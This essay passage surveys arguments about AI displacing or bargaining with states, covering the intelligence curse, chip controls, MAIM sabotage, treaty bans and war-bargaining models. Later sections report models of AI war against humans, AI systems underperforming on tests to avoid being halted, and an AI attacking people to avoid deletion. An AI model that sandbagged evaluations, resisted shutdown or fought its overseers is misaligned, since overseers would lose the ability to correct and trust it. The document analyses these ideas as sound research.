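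The result depends on how far a state can fall behind and still survive. With a margin of 6 points instead of 3, all three forms would survive and people could choose the best one. Nuclear weapons, alliances and distance all widen the margin, and many countries today survive despite being far weaker than their neighbours. So competition puts pressure on governments to give up control, but it would force them to do so only if AI made falling behind much more dangerous than it is now.

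### Soldiers, schools and oil

The historical argument starts with armies. Drago and Laine take an example from MacInnes and colleagues. Bronze was scarce, so bronze weapons favoured a small elite in chariots. Iron could equip large infantry armies, and economic inequality fell after it spread. A popular extension connects armoured knights with aristocracy, and muskets and mass conscription with modern democracy. On this view, ordinary people gained the vote because rulers needed them as riflemen, and they would lose their political power if drones took over the fighting.

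The theory that states became democratic because they needed soldiers doesn't fit the dates very well. Pikes, longbows and guns had ended the dominance of heavy cavalry by about 1500, but mass democracy came centuries later. There are also plenty of counterexamples. Prussia conscripted its men while weighting their votes by the taxes they paid, and the Soviet Union had an enormous army and no free elections. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without conscripting them. Ancient Athens fits better, since it relied on its citizens as infantry and on poorer men to row its warships, though only 10–20% of its residents were citizens. Democracies may also have spread for other reasons, such as their ability to raise more tax and to change rulers without civil war. The need for soldiers probably strengthened demands for the vote in some countries, but it was neither necessary nor sufficient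 for democracy.

In Ukraine, both sides have so far used drones alongside infantry, not in place of it. Governing a population also takes more than winning battles. Rebels can sabotage mines, roads and power lines for years, and a ruler who wants taxes needs people to go to work. But a government whose machines worked the mines and factories could manage without the population's cooperation, and might expel or kill the people who resisted.

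The evidence from schools is harder to interpret. Kulveit and colleagues say that states invested in public education because they needed educated workers and motivated soldiers. Yet *Education or Indoctrination?*, an article they cite by the political scientist Agustina Paglayan, concerns the violent origins of public school systems. If rulers built schools to teach obedience, they depended more on citizens' compliance than on their skills. AI surveillance might secure that compliance more cheaply, or rulers might keep the schools and change the lessons. Kulveit and colleagues also point to South Korea and Taiwan, where autocracies invested in education and became democracies about two generations later, but Singapore also educated its people and has been governed by the same party since 1959.

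Oil states are the closest comparison, because their governments can get much of their income without their citizens' work. Political scientists call them rentier states. They tend to have slower growth, more poverty and less democracy than other countries. This pattern is known as the resource curse, and Drago and Laine named the intelligence curse after it. They cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not. Most published studies find that oil harms democracy, but some credible ones find no effect, an effect only in certain places or periods, or a benefit.

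A government's dependence on resource income is, on its own, a poor guide to how its citizens will fare. According to *The Intelligence Curse*, oil supplies about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, and mining supplies about a third in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The essay suggests that the curse will have taken hold in other countries when their budgets look like these. But this test would not distinguish Norway from Congo, which get nearly the same share of revenue from resources. Norway has the world's second-highest score on the Human Development Index, while almost three quarters of Congolese live on less than $2.15 a day.

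Drago and Laine also discuss a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Each country had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and an autocrat who had held power since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers spend on welfare when they fear revolt, and that this explains Oman's generosity.

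Oman's example counts against a simple link between taxation and good government, but it supports Kulveit and colleagues' broader point about implicit control. Oman's rulers didn't need to tax their people, but they had reason to fear them. Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and cheap drones to remove that fear as well.

Norway is the best counterexample, with an oil fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen. The economist Steinar Holden, who has advised its finance ministry, points out that Norway was already a stable democracy with a capable bureaucracy, little corruption and active media when it discovered oil. But these advantages did not guarantee success. NUPI's *Public brainpower critical for managing natural resources* reports that early developments seemed in some ways to be heading towards corruption, under the influence of powerful people in the security sector. PESD, an energy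 research programme at Stanford, describes a "messy and political" history in which the system of governance curbed the national oil company at a few key moments. Voters' frustration at being unable to spend the fund has probably reduced their trust in politics, according to *Oil Wealth Dissatisfaction and Political Trust in Norway*, which considers this a mild form of the resource curse.

Norway shows that a strong democracy can withstand a large income that doesn't depend on its citizens' work. But Norwegians still work, pay taxes and serve in the army, and democracy has not yet been tested in a state that doesn't need its citizens at all.

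AI could be worse for citizens than oil, because it wouldn't run out and could replace the people who now manage and guard an oil state's wealth. AI income may be less secure than oil income, though, because a rival can make a model obsolete much faster than an oilfield. A state that had to keep reinvesting to stay ahead might have even less to spare for its people. Drago himself said on the podcast Limitless that such incentives don't guarantee governments will stop caring about ordinary people.

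### Power that the law did not grant

So far the state has chosen to give its work to AI. *Algorithmic A-Legality*, by the legal theorist Scott Veitch, makes the stronger claim that autonomous AI acquires a power that neither comes from the state nor is authorised by it. Veitch describes two stages. In the first, companies use the law, or gaps in it, to build AI quickly and profit from it. When they copy text from the internet to train a model, copyright holders may dispute whether this is legal, but both sides accept that the question has a legal answer.

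In the second stage, the trained system makes decisions its programmers did not make. It isn't a legal person, and punishment doesn't deter it. Veitch therefore calls its conduct "a-legal", meaning it is neither legal nor illegal. He thinks authoritarian governments will have the same trouble as democracies, because they rule by fear and loyalty and an AI system can feel neither.

Veitch says that applying the law to AI is like reading a criminal statute to a horse. But for centuries the law has made owners pay for the damage their horses cause. A government can do the same with an AI system that has a known owner, and it can order the owner to change the system or switch it off. One of Veitch's examples is the software company Palantir, whose chief technology officer said in 2021 that it aimed to become "the US government's central operating system". A company in that position gets its power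 from government contracts, and therefore from the state.

The claim is more plausible for AI agents that run on decentralised networks and control their own money. Hu and colleagues (2025), whom Veitch cites, describe such agents as having "machine sovereignty". If an agent of this kind has no identifiable owner, there is nobody to sue, and officials would have to find the computers it runs on, possibly in several countries. Veitch also expects AI to become too deeply embedded for governments to let it fail, as the banks were in 2008.

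### If voters keep the vote and machines keep the law

Citizens who had lost their jobs could still vote to tax the owners of AI. *The benevolence of the butcher*, a forum post, argues that this probably wouldn't protect them. It describes a scenario in which about 10,000 people own all the automated production, trade with one another and leave everyone else to fend for themselves, and it concludes that a basic income funded by taxing them would depend on their benevolence. That conclusion seems wrong as long as the government commands the police and the army, because owners rely on the state to protect their property and can't simply refuse to pay the tax.

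The government's own incentives are a bigger problem. Kulveit and colleagues point out that redistribution would make citizens depend on the state for their income, which would give the state economic leverage over them. *Position* (2026) proposes taxing tokens, the units of text that AI models process, and urges governments to do so before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. A later government could repeal the tax or spend the money on something else, so an early law would help only if elections and courts still had some power over the government.

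Elections could also continue without deciding much. In a December 2025 interview with Qureshi, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, described how this might happen in the United States. In her scenario, political parties use biased AI systems from technology companies to choose candidates, who compete to offer the most generous handouts. Meanwhile, a small group decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what voters believe. A few people would still be ruling, so this would not by itself mean that AI had replaced the state.

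Hadshar accepts that almost nobody wants such an outcome, but argues that events may move too fast for institutions, that people may be distracted or fail to notice, and that high returns on capital may buy off elites who would otherwise resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, expects much more resistance. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that speeds up disempowerment but leave out feedback that would slow it. His examples run from the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811–12, to the unions that have bargained and gone on strike over AI in the creative industries. He adds that many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled and may be better at organising, and that Europe, China and the United States will probably adopt AI at different speeds.

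Jedlička's objection makes a smooth, worldwide decline less likely. But he concedes that revolts such as the Luddites' often had little lasting direct effect, and a strike works only while the employer needs the strikers. Workers would therefore have to win lasting protections early, and countries that granted such protections would still have to compete with countries that didn't.

Another objection is that engineers could build AI systems to obey the law. A robot soldier that always refused unlawful orders might be a better safeguard than a frightened conscript, and obedient machines in the civil service could carry out elected politicians' decisions more faithfully than people do. But checking software for hidden loyalties is much harder than inspecting a rifle. Laws can also be deeply unjust. A machine that obeyed every statute would have enforced the racial laws that the German Reichstag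 passed at Nuremberg in 1935. Human officials enforced them too, so human discretion is a weak safeguard, but machines built to obey every law would never refuse.

A final objection is that AI has not replaced a state if its leaders direct obedient machines, however badly the state treats its citizens. This is correct if the leaders can overrule the machines and still govern. Much of *Gradual Disempowerment* is about citizens losing control of the state, which could happen while ministers or a dictator keep control. But the leaders would lose control too if competition pushed them to approve the machines' recommendations without reading them.

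*The Chancellor Trap* (2026) describes how a ruler could remain in office while control passed to an automated administration that decides what to report, whom to inform and what goes into first drafts. Its example is an automated scheme for recovering welfare debts, evidently Australia's Robodebt. The scheme treated its debt notices as correct unless poor people could prove otherwise, which the paper argues insulated the Cabinet from the harm. The case supports only part of the argument, since the system was carrying out the government's own policy. The scale of the injustice also led to a Royal Commission, where people could question the officials responsible. Kulveit and colleagues warn that an inquiry into a more automated government might have to rely on AI.

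## Why states might keep the upper hand

The Royal Commission on Robodebt could question the officials responsible because the Australian state was still far stronger than the software it had used. Many writers expect states to remain far stronger than AI. Some deny that AI is the kind of thing that could compete with a state. Others accept that it could, but expect states to shut down a dangerous system or stop one another from building it.

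### A tool for organising people

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, by the political scientist Henry Farrell and colleagues, compares these models to markets and state bureaucracies, which also process information so that many people can coordinate. A later essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University develops the comparison. It defines a social technology as a systematic way of reorganising relations among people, and calls it a category error to see large models as developing into agents. A price, a census category and a language model each reduce a complicated reality to something people can handle, leaving a lot out.

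The details that a social technology leaves out can make some people richer and others poorer. Grain traders in nineteenth-century Chicago sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. The owners of the grain elevators then mixed good grain with worse until the mixture just qualified for a better grade, and farmers felt cheated. The conflict was between two groups of people, the farmers and the elevator owners. If AI is similar, the conflicts it causes will also be between groups of people, rather than between people and AI, and states already settle conflicts of that kind.

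Former US Navy Secretary Richard Danzig (2022) argues in *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* that even a superintelligence would know nothing without data. If it controlled weapons, for example, it would still need to know where to aim them. He points out that bureaucracies command people to supply information and markets entice them to, while machines mostly scavenge or simulate it. He also thinks supervising AI will be more like managing junior officials, whom governments put on probation, audit, promote and dismiss, than like certifying a machine. States have centuries of practice at managing officials, and Danzig considers bureaucracies the most likely tool for controlling machines.

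Danzig's point about data is a weaker reason to expect states to keep the upper hand than it seems. He expects connected devices and simulations to make machines less dependent on bureaucracies and markets. Ministries that use AI agents to do their work also have to give those agents their files.

The Knight essay goes further and disputes that AI could take over officials' work. It mainly argues against the idea, which Dai also held, that AI workers would carry out a leader's orders without distorting them. Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, has described managers who say "jump" to millions of agents at once, and he reportedly expects "AI as governments". The essay replies that officials spend much of their time choosing between aims that can't be measured on a common scale. The Work Projects Administration, an American relief agency of the 1930s and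 1940s, had to choose between stimulating the economy and helping the unemployed immediately. It could not calculate how much weight to give each aim. Officials at every level make such choices and adjust to one another without waiting for instructions from the top.

This shows that a machine couldn't find the correct trade-off, because there isn't one. Human officials can't find one either, so they simply choose, and a machine could do the same. A government that let a machine choose would have handed over a political decision, which is how AI would replace the state from within. The argument gives governments a good reason to keep such decisions, but it doesn't show that they will.

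The essay is more convincing about information. China's leaders have judged provincial officials by statistics such as economic growth, and the officials have learned to manipulate the figures. If the leaders relied on AI-written reports, their subordinates would try to manipulate the documents the AI reads. Authoritarian governments also repress the open dissent that a model would need to learn from to predict unrest. An automated state could therefore be badly informed, though its rivals might be too.

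*The Digital Gorilla* rejects the comparison between AI and markets. It treats some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, beside people, the state and enterprises. It counts something as an actor if others have to organise their behaviour around it, treat its outputs as decisions, and can't easily bypass or override it. A market doesn't meet this test because it has no identifiable body that acts, whereas an AI system has definite boundaries and produces particular decisions.

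The paper's examples suggest that the last part of the test matters most. An AI system becomes more of an actor as it becomes harder to remove. In 2020 the British government used an algorithm to grade students whose exams it had cancelled. The algorithm marked down students from disadvantaged schools, and after a public outcry the government abandoned it and went back to teachers' assessments. A government that can drop an algorithm is still in charge of it. Britain's welfare department had more trouble dropping a system that wrongly flagged about 200,000 benefit claims as possible fraud. Claimants had no real way to contest the flags because front-line staff also relied on the system, and the department paused only parts of it.

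*The Digital Gorilla* also describes AI's legitimacy as borrowed, because it comes entirely from the people and institutions that rely on the system. A state that fails can apologise, hold hearings and change its leaders, but an AI system depends on people to repair the trust it has lost. The paper predicts that in a crisis states will regain dominance over physical force, while AI systems and data-rich organisations will gain more influence over what people believe, which could affect when a government uses force and against whom.

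States could lose even if AI is only a tool. Danzig observes that machines threaten bureaucracies and markets in the way that those two threatened and eventually displaced feudalism, which happened without either having intentions of its own. He adds that engineers invent things faster than societies agree on how to regulate them. *The Third Artificial Intelligence* (2026) predicts that capital will adopt AI faster than the state does. Bond markets already limit what governments can spend, and investors with better AI could limit it further. The view of AI as a social technology is therefore a much stronger argument against expecting a machine rebellion than for expecting states to keep their place.

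### Closing a company in time

If some AI systems did become rivals to states, the states would start with large physical advantages. An AI company's staff and data centres are on some state's territory. Courts can freeze the company's accounts, police can arrest its directors, and officials can cut off its electricity.

States also control the supply of chips. Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, argued in Persuasion magazine in June 2026 that this supply chain is unusually narrow. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced AI chips, ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that builds the machines TSMC needs, and the American firm Nvidia designs most of the leading chips. Miotti added that the US government had already used export controls to make Anthropic disable two models.

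In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues propose extending this control to chips a country has already sold. Sellers would need a licence naming each chip's recipient, and inspectors would check the chips' locations against the records. Updated firmware could let a chip estimate its position from signal delays, to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, and stop working if it was in the wrong country. A chip could also require regular permission to keep running, so a government could disable it from abroad by withholding permission. The paper doesn't claim these measures would be perfectly secure.

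Most states have little of this power, though. A country without chip factories or large data centres can shut down what is on its own soil, but it can't make a foreign company stop training a model. The argument from physical control is therefore much stronger for the United States than for a country like Portugal.

Gradual progress in AI would also favour governments, as *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) explains. If officials can see early on that a project will eventually overpower them, they can interfere before it does, and other states can build similar systems to keep up. A system could take them all by surprise only if its abilities grew extremely fast. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, since a country that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons isn't at anyone's mercy.

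Suppose a government needs 12 months after the first clear warning to seize a company. At the pace METR estimated for Anthropic, the systems would make nearly two years of progress, measured at the old rate, in that time. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a much faster case, in which 10,000 copies of an AI researcher each work 100 times as fast as a person but speed up AI development only tenfold. The systems would then make ten years of progress in the same 12 months, and a plan the government made at the start might be useless against the systems that existed by the end.

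Slow progress is also dangerous, because a government that waits for undeniable proof of a threat may already depend on the systems by the time it wants to switch them off. Hendrycks and colleagues add that people would meanwhile forget how to do the work themselves. Early warning helps only if officials keep the means to act on it, for example by paying for staff and backup systems that seem wasteful in a normal year.

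### Sabotage between rivals

A government might be unwilling to stop its own country's most advanced project, especially if it hoped to win a war with it. Hendrycks and colleagues think that its rivals would stop the project instead. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It works like this:

1. A state starts a project to build superintelligence first and so gain lasting dominance over the others.
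2. Its rivals are in danger whatever happens. If the state loses control of the system, the system threatens everyone. If the state keeps control, it can dictate terms to its rivals.
3. The rivals find out about the project by spying. The paper claims that a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies.
4. The rivals sabotage the project, starting with the least visible methods. Insiders or hackers could corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often. If this didn't work, the rivals could openly attack cooling systems and power stations, then bomb data centres, and finally threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.
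5. The state can't protect the project. Data centres above ground can't be defended against hypersonic missiles at present. Underground ones would take three to five times as long to build and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still reach them.
6. Governments can foresee all this, so they don't start such a project, or they let their rivals inspect their work to avoid an attack.

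Hendrycks and colleagues say that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, but that governments would have to maintain it. In a 1972 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. AI powers could similarly agree not to fortify their data centres. They could also state which actions would provoke which response, and build data centres far from cities. Inspections would help rivals avoid attacking data centres that only run consumer services. AI systems might carry out the inspections, since they could report whether a site was complying without revealing anything else about it.

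The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest on detection. A missile launch is hard to mistake for anything else, but a dangerous training run may look much like a harmless one. Rivals would have to judge how close a project was to success from stolen fragments of information. They might strike too early and attack a foreign company for nothing, or strike too late for it to help. Katzke and Futerman note that projects would be harder to identify if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to train with much less computing power.

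Covert sabotage also conflicts with deterrence. The paper recommends attacks that victims could mistake for ordinary failures, because training runs often fail for no obvious reason. Yet it also says that every side's readiness to attack must be common knowledge. A government whose training run had failed might not know whether anyone had sabotaged it, and might retaliate against an innocent country.

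Escalation is the most serious problem. Katzke and Futerman, who wrote before *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared, also predict that states would attack a rival's project, but they count this among the dangers of a race. A state would be more likely to launch a cyberattack or conventional strike if it expected only a limited war, and that expectation could be wrong. They cite a war game in which the states that had fallen behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

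Spies could also steal a model and use it, which would spread the technology that MAIM is meant to hold back. Katzke and Futerman describe a dilemma for the leading state, whose rivals keep pace if their spying succeeds and have more reason to attack if it fails.

Even if MAIM worked perfectly, it would stop only a conspicuous bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues also want governments to adopt AI weapons and carefully integrate AI into military command to stay competitive. They also warn that armed forces could become so dependent on automated defences that governments would have no real choice about using them. MAIM would not prevent this, because rivals would not attack a country for relying too heavily on its own software.

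### A treaty against superintelligence

Other writers want states to ban superintelligence by treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues think a voluntary moratorium would fail because armed forces want some of the capabilities meant to trigger a pause, such as hacking. They add that nobody could verify compliance, and that states would break a treaty that wasn't backed by the threat of force.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept that a ban on superintelligence would need force, but argue in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that states that understood the danger would have no motive to cheat. On their view, nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, so a country that built one in secret would be killing its own leaders and their children. If a government didn't believe this, an alliance of great powers could warn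 it that they would treat any attempt to build one as a threat to their own lives. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the United States bombed Iran in June 2025 to disrupt its ability to make nuclear weapons.

Miotti argues that states could detect violations. Data centres for advanced AI use as much power as small cities and show up in satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group, used freely available images to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates. Countries inside the agreement could respond to cheating with sanctions, export controls and shared intelligence. Miotti thinks political support is wider than people realise, and lists Susan Rice, Steve Bannon and Admiral Mike Mullen among those who called for a prohibition in 2025.

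The argument about motives depends largely on how likely leaders think disaster is. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a reckless state might go ahead if it saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. Experts disagree about the probability of disaster, and a government that wants to build the technology can always find some who give a low figure. Before a ban could rely on self-interest, its supporters would have to convince leaders that the risk is high, and they haven't yet convinced AI researchers as a group.

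The nuclear precedent is also less encouraging for a ban on superintelligence than it looks. Miotti observes that nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon in a conflict since 1945, but several states have built them, including North Korea, which broke international law to do so. The world survived those failures because states can keep bombs for decades without using them. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a superintelligence is fatal as soon as someone builds it, so a ban with as many violators as the nuclear rules have had would fail completely. Enforcing a ban against a nuclear power would also be far more dangerous than the strike on Iran.

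Miotti concedes that a ban may be enforceable only for a while. Better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips could, perhaps within a few years, reduce the necessary equipment so much that nobody could monitor it. Yudkowsky and Soares hope to gain about 80 years, which is hard to reconcile with that timeline unless the treaty also restricts research on algorithms and chips.

In practice, a ban and MAIM may be similar. A treaty enforced, as a last resort, by air strikes is close to MAIM with written rules, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to push states towards inspections. Written rules would at least make governments less likely to misread their rivals' intentions. Neither plan involves a bargain with the AI systems.

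### States that adapt and states that shrink

States differ greatly in how well they cope with new technology, so AI might strengthen some and ruin others. Samuel Hammond explores this possibility in *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of essays published by the Foundation for American Innovation. He starts from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that companies exist because finding, bargaining with and supervising contractors is often more expensive than doing the work in-house. Hammond thinks that governments grew for similar reasons, and that AI will change these costs enough to alter which tasks a government should do itself.

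One of these costs is monitoring officials. Hammond cites a study of the American federal bureaucracy from 1817 to 1905 by the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso. They drew on differences in when railways and telegraph lines reached each place, and found that the bureaucracy grew as politicians became better able to monitor distant officials. This suggests that AI should make the state bigger, since it makes monitoring far cheaper still.

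Hammond nevertheless expects liberal governments to become weaker relative to the rest of society. He argues that private organisations will adopt AI sooner, and that constitutional rights will keep governments from using it as freely as companies can. If AI could detect lies almost perfectly, an American court still couldn't force a defendant to take the test, but an employer might secretly run it on a recording of a job interview.

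Hammond also borrows the "narrow corridor" from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that liberty survives where state and society are both strong and keep each other in check. The state becomes despotic if society is too weak, and it can't protect its citizens if it is too weak itself. Hammond wants governments to stay in the corridor by using AI themselves, giving up tasks that AI makes obsolete, and agreeing to new limits on their own power.

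A later essay in the series describes what Hammond expects if the United States government hardly changes. In the early 2030s, AI accountants make taxes harder to collect, AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm the courts, and businesses take their disputes to private arbitration. By the late 2030s, neighbourhoods run their own surveillance, and the federal government mostly manages contracts. After 2040, countries are police states or monarchies, failed states, or open societies with highly automated governments like Estonia's. The United States would count as a failed state except for some scattered, well-run private cities. Around 2045, engineers in one of these cities finish training a superintelligence, and no government is left that could stop them.

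Hammond's best historical evidence is Uber and its competitors. In New York, he writes, taxis' share of trips fell from about 90% to about 10% in five years, and private platforms with their own rating systems took over from a public commission. But Uber still relies on public roads and courts, and Danzig notes that governments have since tried to regulate it. A state that buys or licenses a service hasn't lost its monopoly on force. Hammond's scenario becomes dangerous for the state when the state can no longer collect taxes or provide security, and taxi apps are weak evidence about whether that will happen.

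The legal limits may also hold governments back less than Hammond supposes. Officials who are barred from collecting certain data can sometimes buy it from companies. Even in his scenario, strong states use AI to conquer their failed neighbours. Many existing states disappear, but the state survives as a form of organisation, and the countries that adapt fastest get larger.

### What a race assumes

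The usual reason for adapting as fast as possible is that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman ask what else would follow if this were true, without arguing that it is.

A system with such an advantage could by definition defeat the armed forces of a great power, including its makers' own if they lost control of it. Its makers would also be more likely to lose control than in a world of slow progress, because the system could get so far ahead of every rival only by improving extremely fast. Methods of control that worked on one version might fail on the next, and a government in a race would have little time to find out. Even if the system obeyed, the few people in command of it would have the same advantage over their own parliament and courts as over foreign armies.

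Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state would prefer to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, both states get 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it should get 2 and the other 0. (The paper's table swaps these two numbers, which would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival did.) Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. A state can expect 10p points if it holds back and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, if it races. Holding back is better whenever p is greater than 1/9, so a state would need to be only about 11% confident that its rival will hold back.

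In another example from the same paper, holding back requires far more trust. The United States sees a 10% chance that it would lose control of its own superintelligence. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad, so it builds. On these assumptions, it would hold back only if it were more than 90% confident that China would too. The first example requires so little trust because mutual restraint there is worth five times as much as winning.

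The other dangers of a race lower the required confidence. If building also carried an independent 20% risk of a catastrophic war or a coup, the total risk would be 28% (1 − 0.9 × 0.8), and the United States would hold back if it was more than 72% confident. Inspections might provide that much confidence, but a leader who thought his own engineers were unusually careful would demand more.

Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from ordinary civilian AI, partly because the project would need the largest data centres. This may be optimistic. Miotti points out that the leading AI companies openly say they are trying to build superintelligence, and these companies also sell AI to the public. An inspector might therefore find a company using the same chips for both.

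States may also race without expecting a decisive advantage. A slightly better air force or a faster-growing economy is reason enough to adopt AI quickly, and few rivals would risk a war to prevent either. Katzke and Futerman doubt that a treaty could cover AI in general, because its military and civilian uses are hard to separate. Governments could therefore avoid a race to superintelligence and still compete to hand more of their ordinary work to AI.

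## Whether agreements could bind states and AI systems

States could also bargain with AI systems. A government and a powerful AI system might want very different things and still prefer a deal to a fight, as rival governments usually do. Whether the deal would last depends on what either side would do once it was strong enough to break it.

### Why rivals fight when a deal would be cheaper

The political scientist James Fearon set out the bargaining model of war in 1995 to explain why rational leaders ever go to war. War destroys lives and property, so it leaves less to share. Some peaceful division should therefore suit both sides better than fighting, even if one of them is almost certain to win.

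Suppose a state and an AI system both want a prize worth 100 points. If they fought, the winner would take the prize, and each side would lose 10 points whoever won. The state would win with probability 0.7, so war is worth 60 points to the state (0.7 × 100 − 10) and 20 to the AI (0.3 × 100 − 10). Both sides would therefore prefer any division that gives the state between 60 and 80 points to fighting. These divisions make up the bargaining range, which is 20 points wide because the two sides would lose a total of 20 points by fighting.

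Hidden information can eliminate this range. If the AI also puts its own chance of winning at 0.7, each side expects 60 points from war, and no division of 100 points can give both of them that much. They can't always settle the disagreement by sharing information, because each has a reason to exaggerate its strength, and proving that strength can reduce it. An AI system that revealed the software flaw it planned to exploit, for example, could no longer use it.

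War can also break out when both sides have complete information. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell traced wars to situations in which both sides would gain from an agreement, but one will later have reason and power to break it. *freeing thucydides*, a forum post about AI and war, describes the best-known case, in which a rising state cannot guarantee that it will keep an agreement once it is stronger, so a declining rival may prefer to fight while it still can.

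Suppose there is a prize of 100 points in each of two periods. If there is a war, each side still loses 10 points, and the winner takes everything that remains. The state would win with probability 0.7 now, but the AI is improving quickly, so the state's chance falls to 0.1 by the second period.

- If the state attacks now, both prizes are at stake. War is worth 130 points to the state (0.7 × 200 − 10) and 50 to the AI (0.3 × 200 − 10).
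- If the state waits, the AI will later be able to get 80 points by fighting (0.9 × 100 − 10), so it will leave the state at most 20. Even if the AI gives up the whole of the first prize, the state ends with at most 120 points.
- The state therefore attacks, since 130 is more than 120.
- A binding promise to split both prizes 70/30 would give the state 140 points and the AI 60. Both would prefer this to war.

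The AI would make that promise, but the state has no reason to believe it, because in the second period the AI would get 30 points by keeping its word and 80 by fighting. Unless breaking the promise carries a penalty of more than 50 points, the two sides go to war even though neither wanted to.

Losing power does not always lead to war, though. If the state still had more than a 0.2 chance of winning in the second period, it could hope to do better by waiting. War becomes a danger when the loss of power is large and fast compared with the cost of fighting.

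### Applying the model to AI

Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, applied the model to AI in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025). He considers AI systems that have goals conflicting with people's, can reason about strategy, and are roughly as powerful as humans. He leaves out much stronger systems because the model doesn't fit them. They wouldn't weigh the costs of conflict with people, just as people who step on anthills don't weigh the costs of conflict with ants.

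Goldstein thinks that if AI systems needed a government to wage war, they could build one gradually, and so become an organising agent. They might begin with strikes against the companies that employ them, then pool money for shared projects, vote online, and set up a police force to protect them from people and rogue AI. If that force became strong enough, it could collect taxes. But he adds that they could fight a civil war inside an existing state without a government of their own, and that weak states would be the most vulnerable.

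Goldstein argues that war between people and AI is more likely than the history of human conflict would suggest, because the two sides are more likely to disagree about who would win. Nobody can measure AI capabilities well, nobody has fought such a war before, and the two sides may draw different conclusions from the same evidence. He recommends investing in monitoring and designing AI systems that analyse information much as people do.

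Monitoring could backfire, however. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) analyses a model in which people would halt any AI system they knew to be highly capable. If such systems are fairly rare, each has a reason to do badly on tests, even if its goals match people's, because it cannot pursue them once halted. It will hide its ability if it loses less by hiding than the value of continuing multiplied by the chance of escaping detection. For example, if continuing is worth 100 points and the tests catch 60% of the systems that hide their ability, hiding is worthwhile if it loses the system fewer than 40 points. Mohseni concludes that the decision to halt a system should not depend on its capability alone.

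The two-period example illustrates Goldstein's concern about shifts in power. AI systems improve as developers add data and computing power, sometimes in jumps, and they may eventually improve themselves. Goldstein proposes capping this improvement. In the example, a cap that kept the state's later chance of winning above 0.2 would make peace possible without any promise from the AI. But a single government could not impose such a cap on the world, so the cap would first require the kind of agreement between states that Yudkowsky and Soares want.

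Goldstein also worries that the two sides could not limit a war once it started. Human enemies sometimes spare cities, stop at a river or treat prisoners decently, because each side has cities, borders and soldiers and can expect the other to respect the same limit. The economist Thomas Schelling called such obvious points of agreement focal points. AI systems may have no civilians or territory, which would leave few limits that protect both sides. Goldstein suggests giving them some territory. That might help to contain a war, but if the land included power stations and chip factories, the state would give up the physical advantages that now make it stronger.

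He also proposes letting AI systems take part in democratic politics, as citizens of existing states or of a new democratic AI state. This might give them a peaceful way to achieve their goals. But software can copy itself, so if a state gave each copy a vote, the copies could outvote its human citizens.

In a forum comment on Goldstein's summary of the paper, one reader objected that the argument assumes people can negotiate with the AI, when the danger may be more like a hurricane. Bargaining requires a system that responds to offers and threats in a fairly stable way, but it doesn't require formal negotiation. An AI system that behaved well when doing so got it more computing power would be responding to a bargain of sorts.

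### Contracts, property and the right to sue

A state and an AI system that cannot trust a broad promise of peace might still be able to trust each other over small things. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Goldstein build on this idea by proposing that AI systems have the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. Companies, which aren't human either, already have these rights.

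Salib and Goldstein start from current law, under which a company owns its AI system and may delete or retrain it at will. A system with its own goals would expect this and try to prevent it, and the state would side with the company. In their simplified model, each side can either "attack", which means permanently disabling the other, or "ignore", which means leaving it alone. For people, attacking includes shutting the system down. The scores given to the outcomes are invented, and only their order matters.

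| | People attack | People ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI ignores | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

In this prisoner's dilemma, the AI scores higher by attacking, whatever people do. It gets 1,000 instead of 0 if they attack, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if they don't. People face the same payoffs, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects deletion.

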